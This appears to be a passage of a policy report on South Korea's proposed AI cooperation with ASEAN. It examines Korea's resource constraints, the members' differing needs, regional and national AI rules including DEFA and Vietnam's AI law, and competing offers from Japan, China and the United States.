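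Korea also wants to depend less on China and the United States. China and Taiwan together bought $84.1 billion of its chips in 2025, about three and a half times as much as Vietnam did. KIET warned that trade policies, export controls and US-China rivalry could hurt these sales, and recommended more cooperation with ASEAN and India.

Moving production to Vietnam only partly solves this. The United States is the largest market for the wireless equipment, computers and home appliances that Korean companies make in Vietnam. A company that shifts work there from China becomes less exposed to Beijing, but an American tariff on Vietnamese goods could hurt it just as badly. Selling AI services to Southeast Asians would diversify Korea's customers too, though that market is still small.

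Korea can pursue most of these interests without going through ASEAN. In September 2026, Vietnam asked for Korean investment in chips and AI data centres, according to *Vietnam seeks South Korean investment in semiconductors, AI data centers* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The next day, *Vietnam seeks role in South Korea's AI, chip projects* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reported that Korea's prime minister had agreed to create openings for Vietnam in major Korean projects.

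Four days before the Manila summit, Vietnamese and Korean associations and training institutions exchanged eight memoranda on technology, supply chains and training, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Việt Nam* (2026). Such memoranda usually don't commit anyone to spend money, but they show that Vietnam has its own route to Korean companies. Laos, Cambodia and Timor-Leste don't have Vietnam's factories to bargain with, so they would probably gain more from a programme that covers all 11 members.

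### Does Korea have anything to spare?

One objection to supplying ASEAN is that Korea needs its chips, electricity and engineers at home. Memory chips are already scarce. In September, buyers of high-capacity server memory were waiting up to 52 weeks for delivery instead of the usual six, according to 권 (2026), *삼성·SK하이닉스, 3분기 190조 육박...또 사상 최대*. SK hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term agreements with 14 large cloud companies and expects the shortage to last through 2030, Nam reports. Samsung expects it to last until 2028.

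Electricity is a problem too. Korea imports almost all of its oil and gas, and since 2024 large new data centres have had to pass a grid impact assessment. More AI specialists also left Korea than arrived in 2024, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry reported in 2025.

The government is responding by expanding all three. In early November, Lee said spending on AI and chips would double to a record level in 2027 (Shin, 2026, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*). Building part of the new capacity in the southwest makes sense because the region has a lot of solar power that the grid struggles to carry to Seoul. The science ministry is bringing universities and companies together to train people for data centres, chips and physical AI, and has promised a support strategy (김미정, 2026, *정부, 피지컬 AI·데이터센터 인재 키운다…산학협력 강화*).

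These plans may worsen the shortages at first, because a $576 billion cluster will need memory, electricity and engineers for years before it produces much.

But the shortages of memory chips and engineers are a weaker argument against a small regional programme than against a large one. A machine like the one in Jakarta uses a tiny fraction of Korea's memory output, so price and delivery time are bigger obstacles than supply. Korea could order early for several countries at once and get better terms than Laos would alone. Engineers are harder to share, because those teaching in Vientiane are unavailable in Seoul, although Korea could send retired engineers or teach some courses online.

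Southeast Asia can also help ease Korea's chip shortage. Foreign investors are putting billions more dollars into chip packaging, testing and materials in Vietnam to meet demand from data centres, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Foreign investors pour billions into Vietnam's semiconductor sector* (2026). Korea can add to the chip supply by training Vietnamese engineers for this work.

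## What do Southeast Asian governments want from AI partners, and which rules apply?

Southeast Asian governments ask AI partners for computing power, training and a bigger share of the industry for their own factories and mines. They also want to keep dealing with both China and the United States. A joint programme would mostly have to follow national rules, because ASEAN's common rules on AI are voluntary. Trade ministers signed the legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) two days before Lee proposed his AI initiative in Manila, but it is not yet in force and South Korea is not a party.

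### How unequal the members are

In 2024 Singapore had more than 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity on an island smaller than New York City. It had paused approvals for new centres from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about land and electricity, and much of the demand moved to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. By 2025 Johor had several hundred megawatts running and several gigawatts planned. Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have nothing on that scale.

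Nearly everyone in Singapore and Malaysia is online, compared with about six in ten people in Laos and Myanmar. Estimates for Timor-Leste range from a third to a half, and its first submarine cable came ashore only in 2024. Landlocked Laos has to buy international bandwidth through its neighbours. In Myanmar, the war and deliberate shutdowns cut off whole districts.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 61 per cent of working-age people in Singapore used AI tools, the second-highest share in the world and about twice South Korea's. In Timor-Leste, fewer than 61 per cent of working-age people have an internet connection.

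ASEAN members need quite different things from South Korea. Singapore needs little help getting people to use AI, though it might want a research partner. Malaysia has data centres and wants better jobs from them. In Timor-Leste, the first obstacles for ministries are internet connections, electricity costs and a lack of staff.

The chair's statement from ASEAN's May summit in Cebu, in the Philippines, calls for targeted training in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam and Timor-Leste (ASEAN, 2026). In June, Indonesia warned that unequal access to AI could deepen the region's existing divisions, according to Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026).

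### Computing power and training

The Cebu statement also comes closest to a common request for computing power. In it, the leaders welcomed a Philippine plan for an AI hub that would offer small and medium-sized firms tools, training and advice. The hub would also help with what they called the "sovereign compute gap", meaning that the region's governments and companies control too little of the computing power they depend on. They proposed closing it with shared computing on an industrial scale.

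ASEAN describes the Korean-backed supercomputer in Jakarta as accessible to all member states, but it is a research machine. If a small firm in Cebu wants software to answer customers or predict its stock, it can use an existing model instead of training one, but it needs cheap, steady access and someone to set it up. Ordinary data centres can provide that access, and so could the Korean processors designed to run trained models.

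Health is the other use the leaders singled out. They recognised progress on a regional science programme for AI-driven health research, which would suit the digital health project that KADIF was still reviewing in 2025.

Demand for basic AI training is large. AI Ready ASEAN, a programme that the ASEAN Foundation runs with money from Google's charitable arm, has reached more than 11 million people, including 2.3 million in the Philippines, according to Gadgets Magazine's *AI READY ASEAN REACHES 11 MILLION PEOPLE AND LAUNCHES ITS NEXT PHASE* (2026). The next phase is aimed at about 1.7 million students and runs to the end of 2028. "Reached" may mean only that someone took a short online module, so the total is better evidence of interest than of skills.

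The academies Korea funds train far fewer people than Google does, but in much greater depth. This is probably a better use of Korean money than basic training, which Google already provides. ASEAN's poorer members are short of people who can run a ministry's data systems or tell whether a supplier's product works as advertised.

### Models for local languages

Most large language models learn mainly from English and Chinese text, and they handle Burmese, Khmer or Lao less well. They can also be slower and more expensive to use in those languages. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. A system designed around English may need several times as many tokens for a Lao sentence as for its English translation.

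Singapore's national research programme, AI Singapore, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of free models. The first versions appeared in 2023, alongside a government programme worth S$70 million (about $52 million), more than KADIF's entire budget. The developers built their own tool for dividing text into tokens. About 13 per cent of their training text was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with roughly 0.5 per cent for Llama 2, a leading American model at the time.

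The first SEA-LION models were small and soon fell behind. AI Singapore then switched to larger models that foreign companies had released for free, and trained them further on Southeast Asian text. It has used Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and in late 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. SEA-LION now combines local language data, extra training and testing with an American or Chinese base model.

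This complicates the plan that Lee and Ko described in 2025, for Korea to offer an alternative to the major powers' models. A Korean model could serve as another foundation for SEA-LION, but it would have to compete with Gemma and Qwen, which are free to download and already familiar to AI Singapore's engineers. Korea may do more good by paying for language data. At its launch, SEA-LION covered 11 languages, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese, but not Tetum, which most people in Timor-Leste speak. Companies are unlikely to collect the data for a country of 1.4 million people.

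### Factories, minerals and jobs

Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, focused on industry when he spoke at the same summit as Lee. He wanted ASEAN and Korea to process critical minerals together to strengthen the chip industry. He called Korea a leader in chips and said ASEAN could be "more than just a market", according to Antara News' *Prabowo calls for stronger ASEAN-South Korea strategic partnership* (2026), which relied on a statement from his office. He also asked for a better free trade agreement that covers digital trade, and for closer police cooperation on online scams. Antara News does not report any remarks by him on Lee's AI initiative.

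Five days earlier, Indonesia's ambassador in Seoul, Cecep Herawan, had argued for combining Korean robotics with ASEAN's factories at the World ASEAN Forum, a conference organised by the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. *AI가 노동자 대체해선 안 돼… 혜택 같이 누려야* (이, 2026) reports his argument that ASEAN is where Korea's advanced technology can be used in real production on a large scale. A robot that works in a demonstration still has to work amid dust, heat and irregular parts, and companies use the data they collect in those conditions to improve their machines. On this view, Southeast Asian factories offer something valuable in return for the technology.

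Herawan also said that the partnership should now produce projects that ordinary people can see and feel. He presented Indonesia as the gateway to the whole ASEAN market and a base for AI and advanced manufacturing. Thailand has the same ambition. *태국, 자동화 수요 폭발… 한국 기업에 전방위 협력 ‘러브콜’* (유, 2026) describes the forum's discussion of Thailand's fast-growing demand for automation and discusses whether the country could become the forward base for a smart-factory supply chain across ASEAN. Korea can work with both countries, but it cannot make each of them the regional hub, so a programme for all 11 members would soon lead to disputes over where to locate projects.

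The forum also heard a call, quoted in the headline of 이's report, for AI not to replace workers and for everyone to share its benefits. The worry about jobs is reasonable in a region that has attracted investors mainly with cheap labour. If robots do the assembly, a Korean company has less reason to build a factory in Java instead of at home.

Past forecasts of job losses are a reason for some caution, though. In 2016 the International Labour Organization estimated that 56 per cent of jobs in five ASEAN countries were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Ten years later the region's factories still employ millions of people, partly because wages stayed low enough that robots often didn't save money. Language models may be a more immediate threat, since they can do office tasks. More than 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and similar services, and a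 company can replace a call-centre agent without building a new factory.

The Inquirer reported that ASEAN's labour ministers were due to adopt a declaration on labour markets and social resilience in 2026, to help workers through economic and technological change. Lee could answer the concern more directly by requiring Korean-funded automation projects to include retraining and publish how many jobs they add or remove.

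### Freedom to deal with rival powers

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told fellow leaders at summits in Manila that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or how governments control it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Still, Malaysia depends on these corporations, the biggest of which are American, because several are building data centres there. Malaysia also used the summits to ask for closer work with China on AI rules and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

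ASEAN officials take a similar approach. In May 2026 the bloc's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, spoke at the opening of a China-ASEAN centre for AI industry in Beijing (Kao (2026), *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*). In Shanghai two months later, he praised China's leadership but also hoped for AI rules shaped by "a broader coalition" than the largest powers (Kao (2026), *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

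Korea is among the middle-sized countries trying to join that coalition. Australia promoted its AI safety standards in Manila while helping the United States take control of AI supply chains from China, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). The Vietnamese or Malaysian government might see such an offer as an American one in disguise. Korea could face the same suspicion, because its data centres run on Nvidia processors and its ally, the United States, controls their export.

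Some writers want ASEAN to rely less on outsiders. In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) argue that a crisis line between Washington and Beijing may help the two superpowers but won't protect Southeast Asia from the damage their technology causes.

### ASEAN's voluntary rules

A developer who works across the region has to deal with several kinds of rule, few of them binding.

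| Rule | Who has to follow it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | Nobody (voluntary) | In use since February 2024 |
| Generative AI guide and Responsible AI Roadmap | Nobody (voluntary) | Approved in 2025 |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Nobody (voluntary) | Declared in October 2025, formal start due by the end of 2026 |
| DEFA | Member governments | Signed on 14 November 2026, due in force in May 2027 |
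| Vietnam's AI law | Suppliers and users of AI in Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Singapore's model frameworks | Nobody (voluntary) | In use, with new guidance on AI agents since January 2026 |

The ASEAN Guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and human-centred design, and explains how an organisation can apply them. Its most practical advice is to decide how much control people should keep by estimating how likely a wrong decision is and how much harm it would do. An AI system can recommend films on its own, but a cancer diagnosis needs a doctor to make the final decision. For cases in between, a person supervises the system and can override it.

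The first guide said little about systems that produce text and images, so in 2025 ASEAN approved an expanded version that covers false answers, deepfakes, copyright, privacy and bias. A Responsible AI Roadmap followed the same year, with practical steps for governments up to 2030. A Korean team could use these texts as a checklist in all 11 countries, but following them would not give the team legal permission to operate in any country.

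### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as a voluntary body. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, it is meant to pool expertise, spread good practice and advise the officials who already handle digital policy and AI governance.

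CADE's headline that ASEAN "launches" the network was premature. In August 2025, Kao expected the network to be formally established by early 2026 (Kao (2025), *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). In Shanghai in July 2026, he said this would happen "within this year". The network is therefore at least several months late, and the declaration alone doesn't provide staff or laboratories for testing.

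Once the ASEAN AI Safety Network opens, it would be a natural partner for South Korea. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists the network's aims as including research, training and work with ASEAN's dialogue partners, of which South Korea is one. Under Lee's initiative, South Korea's safety institute could help the network test models in Khmer or Burmese.

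### National laws

Vietnam passed Southeast Asia's first general AI law in December 2025. It sorts systems into three levels of risk. High-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, must be assessed before use, some of them by an outside body. Medium-risk systems are mainly those that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. The law sets few rules for the rest, though it requires labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video. Systems already running have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

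Korean companies will find much of this familiar, because Korea's AI Basic Act also singles out high-impact uses and requires labels. But they can't assume that documents prepared for Korean regulators will satisfy Vietnam's.

Singapore publishes model AI frameworks and testing tools and legislates on narrow problems, such as faked videos of election candidates, but has chosen not to pass a general AI law. Malaysia's government announced in 2025 that it was drafting an AI bill. Laos and Timor-Leste have no comparable AI law, so a Korean supplier would face few obstacles there, and the public would have little protection if the product failed. Contracts there would have to cover some of what the law covers in Vietnam, such as who pays when a medical system gives a dangerous answer.

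### DEFA

All 11 ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) on 14 November 2026 in Metro Manila. Negotiations ran from September 2023 to May 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026). In *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, Cepeda (2026) calls it the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and reports that it covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cyber security and AI.

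DEFA is due to enter into force 180 days after the signing, according to *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Cepeda and Ranosa-Joshi, 2026). That would be 13 May 2027, though the date may slip for some members. DEFA replaces ASEAN's agreement on electronic commerce, which members signed in January 2019 but which took effect only in December 2021. As of 15 November, 蕃新聞 had found neither the text of DEFA nor a description of how members will ratify it.

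The forecasts about DEFA also call for caution. Kao said in Shanghai that ASEAN's digital economy would reach $2 trillion by 2030. A more recent report by Google, Temasek and Bain, which Cepeda cites, puts it at $368 billion in 2026 and above $1 trillion by 2035. Unless the two forecasts measure different things, the digital economy would have to grow by more than 50 per cent a year from 2026 to reach Kao's figure.

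The AI provisions may be modest, and the rules on data and software could matter more. The leaders spoke of "cooperation on emerging technologies such as AI" in the Cebu statement, and an agreement to cooperate usually leaves each government free to decide how much it does.

#### Why data flows matter for joint AI

Suppose Korea and ASEAN want to build software that finds tuberculosis in chest X-rays. A model trained only on scans from Singapore might do badly in rural Laos, where the machines are older and patients come to hospital later in their illness. The developers therefore want scans from many countries, and the obvious plan is to collect them on the computer in Jakarta and train the model there.

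Each hospital would then be sending medical records abroad. Vietnam requires an assessment of such transfers, Indonesia sets its own conditions, and some members have no general privacy law. ASEAN has offered standard contract clauses since 2021 to make transfers easier, but they don't override national law. The developers could end up with scans from only the three or four countries where permission was easiest to get, which would defeat the purpose.

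One technical way round this is *federated learning*. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans, which never leave the hospital, and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model's settings. The coordinator averages them, sends out an improved model and repeats the process. But each hospital needs a capable computer and someone to look after it, and the poorest ones have neither. The changes can also reveal something about the patients, so the method needs further protection.

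DEFA could make the first plan easier within ASEAN. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries ready to open data flows in a sector could go ahead together, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security. Health could be one such sector, though the early projects he mentioned involved payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

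DEFA will also cover source code protection, according to *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Such rules usually stop governments from demanding a company's program code as a condition of entering the market. That protects developers, but a health ministry may have a good reason to inspect a diagnostic program, so the exceptions will be important. Sending Vietnamese scans to Seoul would still depend on national law or the upgraded Korea-ASEAN trade agreement.

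### What a programme for all 11 members can do

ASEAN members agree faster when they don't have to change their laws. Their digital ministers decided in February 2023 to write a voluntary AI guide and adopted it a year later. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which binds its members, took two years and eight months to negotiate.

The AI Companionship Initiative could start with work that doesn't require the same AI law in every country. Researchers can share computer time, and teachers can share courses. Members could also share language data, because much of it can come from public documents and broadcasts, though developers would still need to respect copyright. They could also build a common set of test questions in their languages, so that a ministry in Vientiane could check a Korean, American or Chinese product before buying it.

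Services that handle personal data or make decisions about people are harder to offer across the region. DEFA lets willing members go first and others join later, and Korea could do the same with health or welfare projects. But the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund normally expects projects to involve every member, so a scheme for four countries might not qualify. Korea could instead include all 11 members in the training and testing, and let each government decide whether to use the finished service.

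Developers could also design for the strictest law from the start. If they prepare the risk assessment that Vietnam requires, they can give the same file to Cambodia or Timor-Leste at little extra cost. This would help only if officials there have the time and training to read it. The AI Safety Network could lend them specialists but would have no power to approve products on a government's behalf.

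Singapore will have a chance to reduce the duplication when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants to align the members' approaches to AI governance. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that she also plans shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders. A single regulator for 11 countries is very unlikely, but a few governments could agree to accept one another's test results. A developer would then have to prove only once that its software can read an X-ray.

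## How does Korea's offer compare with those of China, Japan and the United States?

Japan's AI offer to ASEAN is most like Korea's, and it is further along. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi proposed it a year before Lee presented his to the leaders, and ASEAN's digital ministers adopted a joint statement on AI with Japan in January 2026. China offers university training, scholarships and powerful models that anyone can download. The United States makes the best chips and models, and its companies have promised the region billions of dollars' worth of data centres. Korea could be a useful extra supplier, especially for the poorer members. But Japan is already offering itself as the alternative to the United States and China, and Southeast Asians trust Japan more than any other major power.

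| | What it supplies | Sums for AI | Conditions | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Computing, training, joint research, help with safe use | None announced for the new initiative; $30 million for KADIF | None published for the new initiative | Proposed to leaders in November 2026; older projects running |
| Japan | Local-language models, training, AI testing, advice on rules | None in the joint statement | None in the joint statement | Joint statement adopted in January 2026; work on a Khmer model agreed |
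| China | Training, AI for industry, downloadable models | None in the premier's summit speech, apart from 100 scholarships | None in the speech | Some courses running; year of AI cooperation due in 2027 |
| United States | Chips, cloud services, leading models | Company investments, including $3.9 billion from Microsoft | Export controls on chips | Export programme ordered in July 2025; some data centres open |

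The sums are not strictly comparable. Microsoft expects to earn its money back, while a scholarship is a gift.

### Japan

Takaichi made her proposal in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the day before Lee's first summit with ASEAN. A one-page summary, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), divides the work into four parts:

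- joint AI projects on social problems, some of them through partnerships between companies and Japan's aid agency;
- help with national AI strategies and laws;
- training, including in AI security, and matching of trained people to jobs;
- research on models for local languages, and a platform for combining data.

Less than three months later, ASEAN and Japanese digital ministers met in Hanoi and adopted the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), which contains 16 commitments. Some closely match the purpose that ASEAN's foreign ministers later gave for Korea's initiative, so officials in ASEAN countries could reasonably wonder how the two programmes differ. The digital ministers promised to help build "locally rooted AI ecosystems" and to jointly create AI solutions to social challenges. Their statement also encourages benefits "fairly shared among all ASEAN Member States",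 which resembles Lee's promise in Manila that everyone would benefit.

Most of the Hanoi commitments begin with a noncommittal verb such as "cooperate", "explore" or "encourage", and none comes with a budget. But the section on safety is more specific than anything Seoul has published about the safe-use part of its own initiative. Japan and ASEAN plan to map the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, onto ASEAN's guide to generative AI. A company could then see where following one also satisfies the other. Japan also supports ASEAN's working group on AI governance in designing safety tests, and Japan and ASEAN plan to cooperate on training through the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

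By the end of 2025, all ASEAN members except Myanmar and Timor-Leste, nine in total, had joined a group of countries that support the Hiroshima Process, according to the *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan is also following up with individual governments. In October 2026 it held a workshop with Vietnam on turning international AI principles into practical measures, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam, Japan step up cooperation on safe, trusted AI* (2026). If Korea's safety institute wants to test models in Southeast Asian languages, it would do better to join this work than to start a second set of tests.

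#### The Khmer model

Japan's first specific project is a large language model for Khmer. Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, agreed in Hanoi to cooperate on one with his Cambodian counterpart, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (2026). The article, from the Japanese agency Jiji Press, is openly enthusiastic and contrasts Japan's "made-to-order" approach with the "pre-packaged" systems of the United States and China. Lee and Ko had made almost the same case for Korea a few months earlier.

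Hayashi said that many ASEAN ministers wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems". That concern would also apply to Japanese and Korean systems unless local engineers can run and change them.

Japanese companies were in the region before the government's initiative. Sony's research arm agreed in 2024 to work with AI Singapore on the SEA-LION models, including testing them in Tamil. In Thailand, the consumer goods company Kao Corporation is developing a model to predict the spread of dengue and other mosquito-borne viruses, with support from a Japanese government programme. Korea's initiative still lacks projects like this, where a health official can judge whether the predictions are good.

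#### Money

Japan's digital ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says it has contributed $2.1 million to its ASEAN fund since 2009, less than half the budget of Korea's Digital Academy. The much larger Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund covers many fields besides technology. Japan put $100 million into it in 2023, five times what Korea contributed to its own ASEAN fund that year, though Korea pays every year and Japan's payment was meant to last more than a year.

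The next large training project will build on a cyber security centre that Japan and ASEAN opened in 2018. It is due to run from June 2027 to May 2031 and add courses on AI security, development and governance for officials, small businesses and the operators of essential services. As of January 2026, the ministry had not settled the cost and described the dates as provisional. Japan also supports a research network of 107 institutions in ten ASEAN countries, which has run 52 joint projects. For 2026 it planned to choose proposals from Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which are among the countries a Korean programme could help most.

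Japan is spending far more at home. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that the government will give up to 1 trillion yen over five years to a consortium under SoftBank, the technology investor, to build a Japanese foundation model. Japan wants to rely less on American and Chinese AI. The South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) adds that Tokyo is pitching its own technology to Asian partners because it fears foreign restrictions on software. Korea has a temporary advantage because its companies already have several large models to show.

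#### Japan in Manila

Takaichi met ASEAN's leaders on 17 November, the day after Lee did. She announced a new partnership to deal with the weaknesses that rapid progress in AI creates, according to 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), which relies on a summary by her office. The newspaper's name for the partnership suggests national security concerns, such as military or cyber threats. EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) calls it an "AI safety and security partnership", which could also cover a medical chatbot that gives bad advice.

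The same summary lists the Co-Creation Initiative among the Japanese programmes that ASEAN leaders mentioned by name and valued. The Korean account of Lee's closed session does not report that they named his programme. The difference is weak evidence, since each government wrote its own flattering account. The leaders had also had a year to get to know Japan's programme.

On 16 November, VOV's *Nhật Bản đề xuất Sáng kiến "Cầu nối châu Á" với ASEAN* (2026) reported that Takaichi was expected to propose another Japanese initiative, "Asia Bridge", on advanced technology. 日本時事新聞's account of the ASEAN meeting does not mention it, but she attended four other summits that day and could have raised it at one of them.

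Japan and Korea are now competing over the same products. In October, Japan held an online session about its initiative at an ASEAN AI summit, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản chủ động thúc đẩy hợp tác AI với ASEAN* (2026). 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan used its October briefing to promote AI for single industries and physical AI, which is also Korea's best prospect. Takaichi promised help with coast guard training and, through ASEANAPOL, with fighting online scams, both of which Lee had cited as achievements the day before. Singapore coordinates ASEAN's relations with Japan and will chair the bloc in 2027, which should make it easier for Tokyo to get its proposals onto the agenda.

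### China

China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke to ASEAN's leaders on the same day as Lee. In *Remarks by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the 29th China-ASEAN Summit* (Li, 2026), he said China and ASEAN would hold a Year of AI Cooperation in 2027 and carry out "AI plus" projects. "AI plus" is Beijing's term for building AI into existing industries, much like "convergence" in Korean policy writing. Li also offered 100 full scholarships for 2027 at the China-ASEAN Digital Academy, an average of about nine per member state. He promised more money for the China-ASEAN Cooperation Fund but gave no amount.

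Li also wanted to explore how Chinese cooperation could fit with DEFA. This may matter more than the scholarships. If China and ASEAN agree on compatible rules for data, a Vietnamese hospital might work more easily with a laboratory in Shenzhen than with one in Seoul. China has already signed an upgraded free trade agreement with ASEAN, with a chapter on the digital economy, while Korean negotiators have held two rounds of talks. China's trade with ASEAN passed $1 trillion in 2025, more than four times Korea's.

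Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) reports that ASEAN's leaders praised the partnership and were ready to build more political trust with China. The Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper, so it has a strong incentive to present the meeting as warm.

#### Universities

Some of China's AI training prepares students for jobs in Chinese companies' factories. Xinhua reported in August 2026 on a course that Shandong University runs with Vietnamese universities and Goertek, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. The first 20 Vietnamese students spent four months in China studying subjects including AI and Chinese, then joined Goertek's branch in Vietnam. The programme is small, but its graduates have jobs, which is a result anyone can check. Korean firms with plants in Vietnam could easily copy it.

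A Laotian deputy education minister said that the National University of Laos and a university in Guangxi, China, had set up a joint AI development centre. Korea's first Digital Academy is also in Laos, so Korea and China may be recruiting from the same small group of computing students. An Indonesian official proposed joint AI projects with China in traditional medicine and new materials. Guizhou, the province that hosted the August meeting, has set up 17 training bases in ASEAN countries and taken 20,900 students, though most of them presumably did not study AI.

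#### Models, cloud services and rules

China's most useful offer to Southeast Asians is the strong AI models its companies publish, which anyone can download and run without a government agreement or an aid budget, as AI Singapore did with Qwen. Chinese firms also sell the computing power to run them. In July 2025 Alibaba opened its third data centre in Malaysia and announced a second in the Philippines.

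At a conference in Shanghai that same month, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city, and China promoted the plan again in July 2026. Beijing says the organization would give developing countries a larger say in AI rules. That has some appeal for small states such as Laos, which have little influence over those rules today. But a body that China founded and hosts would probably also reflect Chinese priorities.

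### The United States

The US programme for exporting AI began with an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Under the order, groups of companies can propose "full-stack" packages that contain chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can use loans, guarantees and diplomacy to support the packages it selects. Seoul also uses the term "full-stack", but American companies lead in processors and models, where Korea is weakest.

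American companies were investing in the region before the order. In 2024 Microsoft promised $2.2 billion for Malaysia and $1.7 billion for Indonesia over four years, together about 130 times KADIF's budget. Amazon, Google and Oracle have also announced multibillion-dollar projects. Most of this money goes to ASEAN's larger or richer members. It also funds commercial data centres, which a Malaysian ministry would have to pay to use like any other customer. So the investment closes only part of the "sovereign compute gap" that ASEAN's leaders complained about in May.

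American companies need a licence to send their best chips to some ASEAN members. Rules from October 2023 required one for Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued another rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, including Southeast Asia, while largely exempting close allies such as South Korea and Japan. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. These quick changes made it hard for buyers to plan data centres.

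Malaysia has faced this pressure from both sides. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on chips from Huawei, the Chinese company under American sanctions, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. In July, after American concern that restricted chips were reaching China through third countries, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export them.

These controls also apply to Korea's offer, because they cover the chips no matter who sells them. Under the 2023 rules, a Korean company building a data centre in Vientiane would have needed an American licence to install Nvidia's best processors. In October 2025 the United States signed technology agreements with South Korea and Japan that provide for cooperation on AI exports. In some projects, Korea may therefore supply part of an American package rather than offer an alternative to it.

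### What surveys say about trust

The best-known survey of regional opinion is the annual *State of Southeast Asia*, from the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. The 2026 edition surveyed about 2,000 people in business, government and research between 5 January and 20 February, according to Kyodo News' *Survey*. These people might buy or regulate foreign AI, but their views may differ from the wider public's. The reported results cover trust and influence in general, not AI specifically.

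Japan was the most trusted major power, at 65.6 per cent, followed by the European Union at 55.9 per cent. Trust in the United States fell from 47.2 per cent in 2025 to 44.0 per cent. American leadership under Trump replaced China's aggressive behaviour as the most common geopolitical worry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026).

If ASEAN had to side with one of the two powers, 52 per cent of survey respondents would choose China and 48 per cent the United States. Asian Pacific Post's *Southeast Asia Tilts Toward China* (2026) notes that this reverses a narrow American lead in 2025. The change is a few percentage points, and The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* quotes Wang Zichen of the Centre for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, warning against reading it as a choice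 for China.

Respondents ranked China as ASEAN's most strategically relevant partner, ahead of the United States and Japan. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, a commentary on the institute's own website, reports that 55.9 per cent also named China as the region's most influential economic power. But worry about both Chinese and American influence outweighs welcome for it, according to Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia Not Choosing Sides but Options*.

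There is much less evidence about Korea. ISEAS's *The State of Southeast Asia* (2024) measured trust in China, the United States, Japan, the European Union and India, but not Korea. If the 2026 edition kept that list, it cannot show how much Southeast Asians trust Korea.

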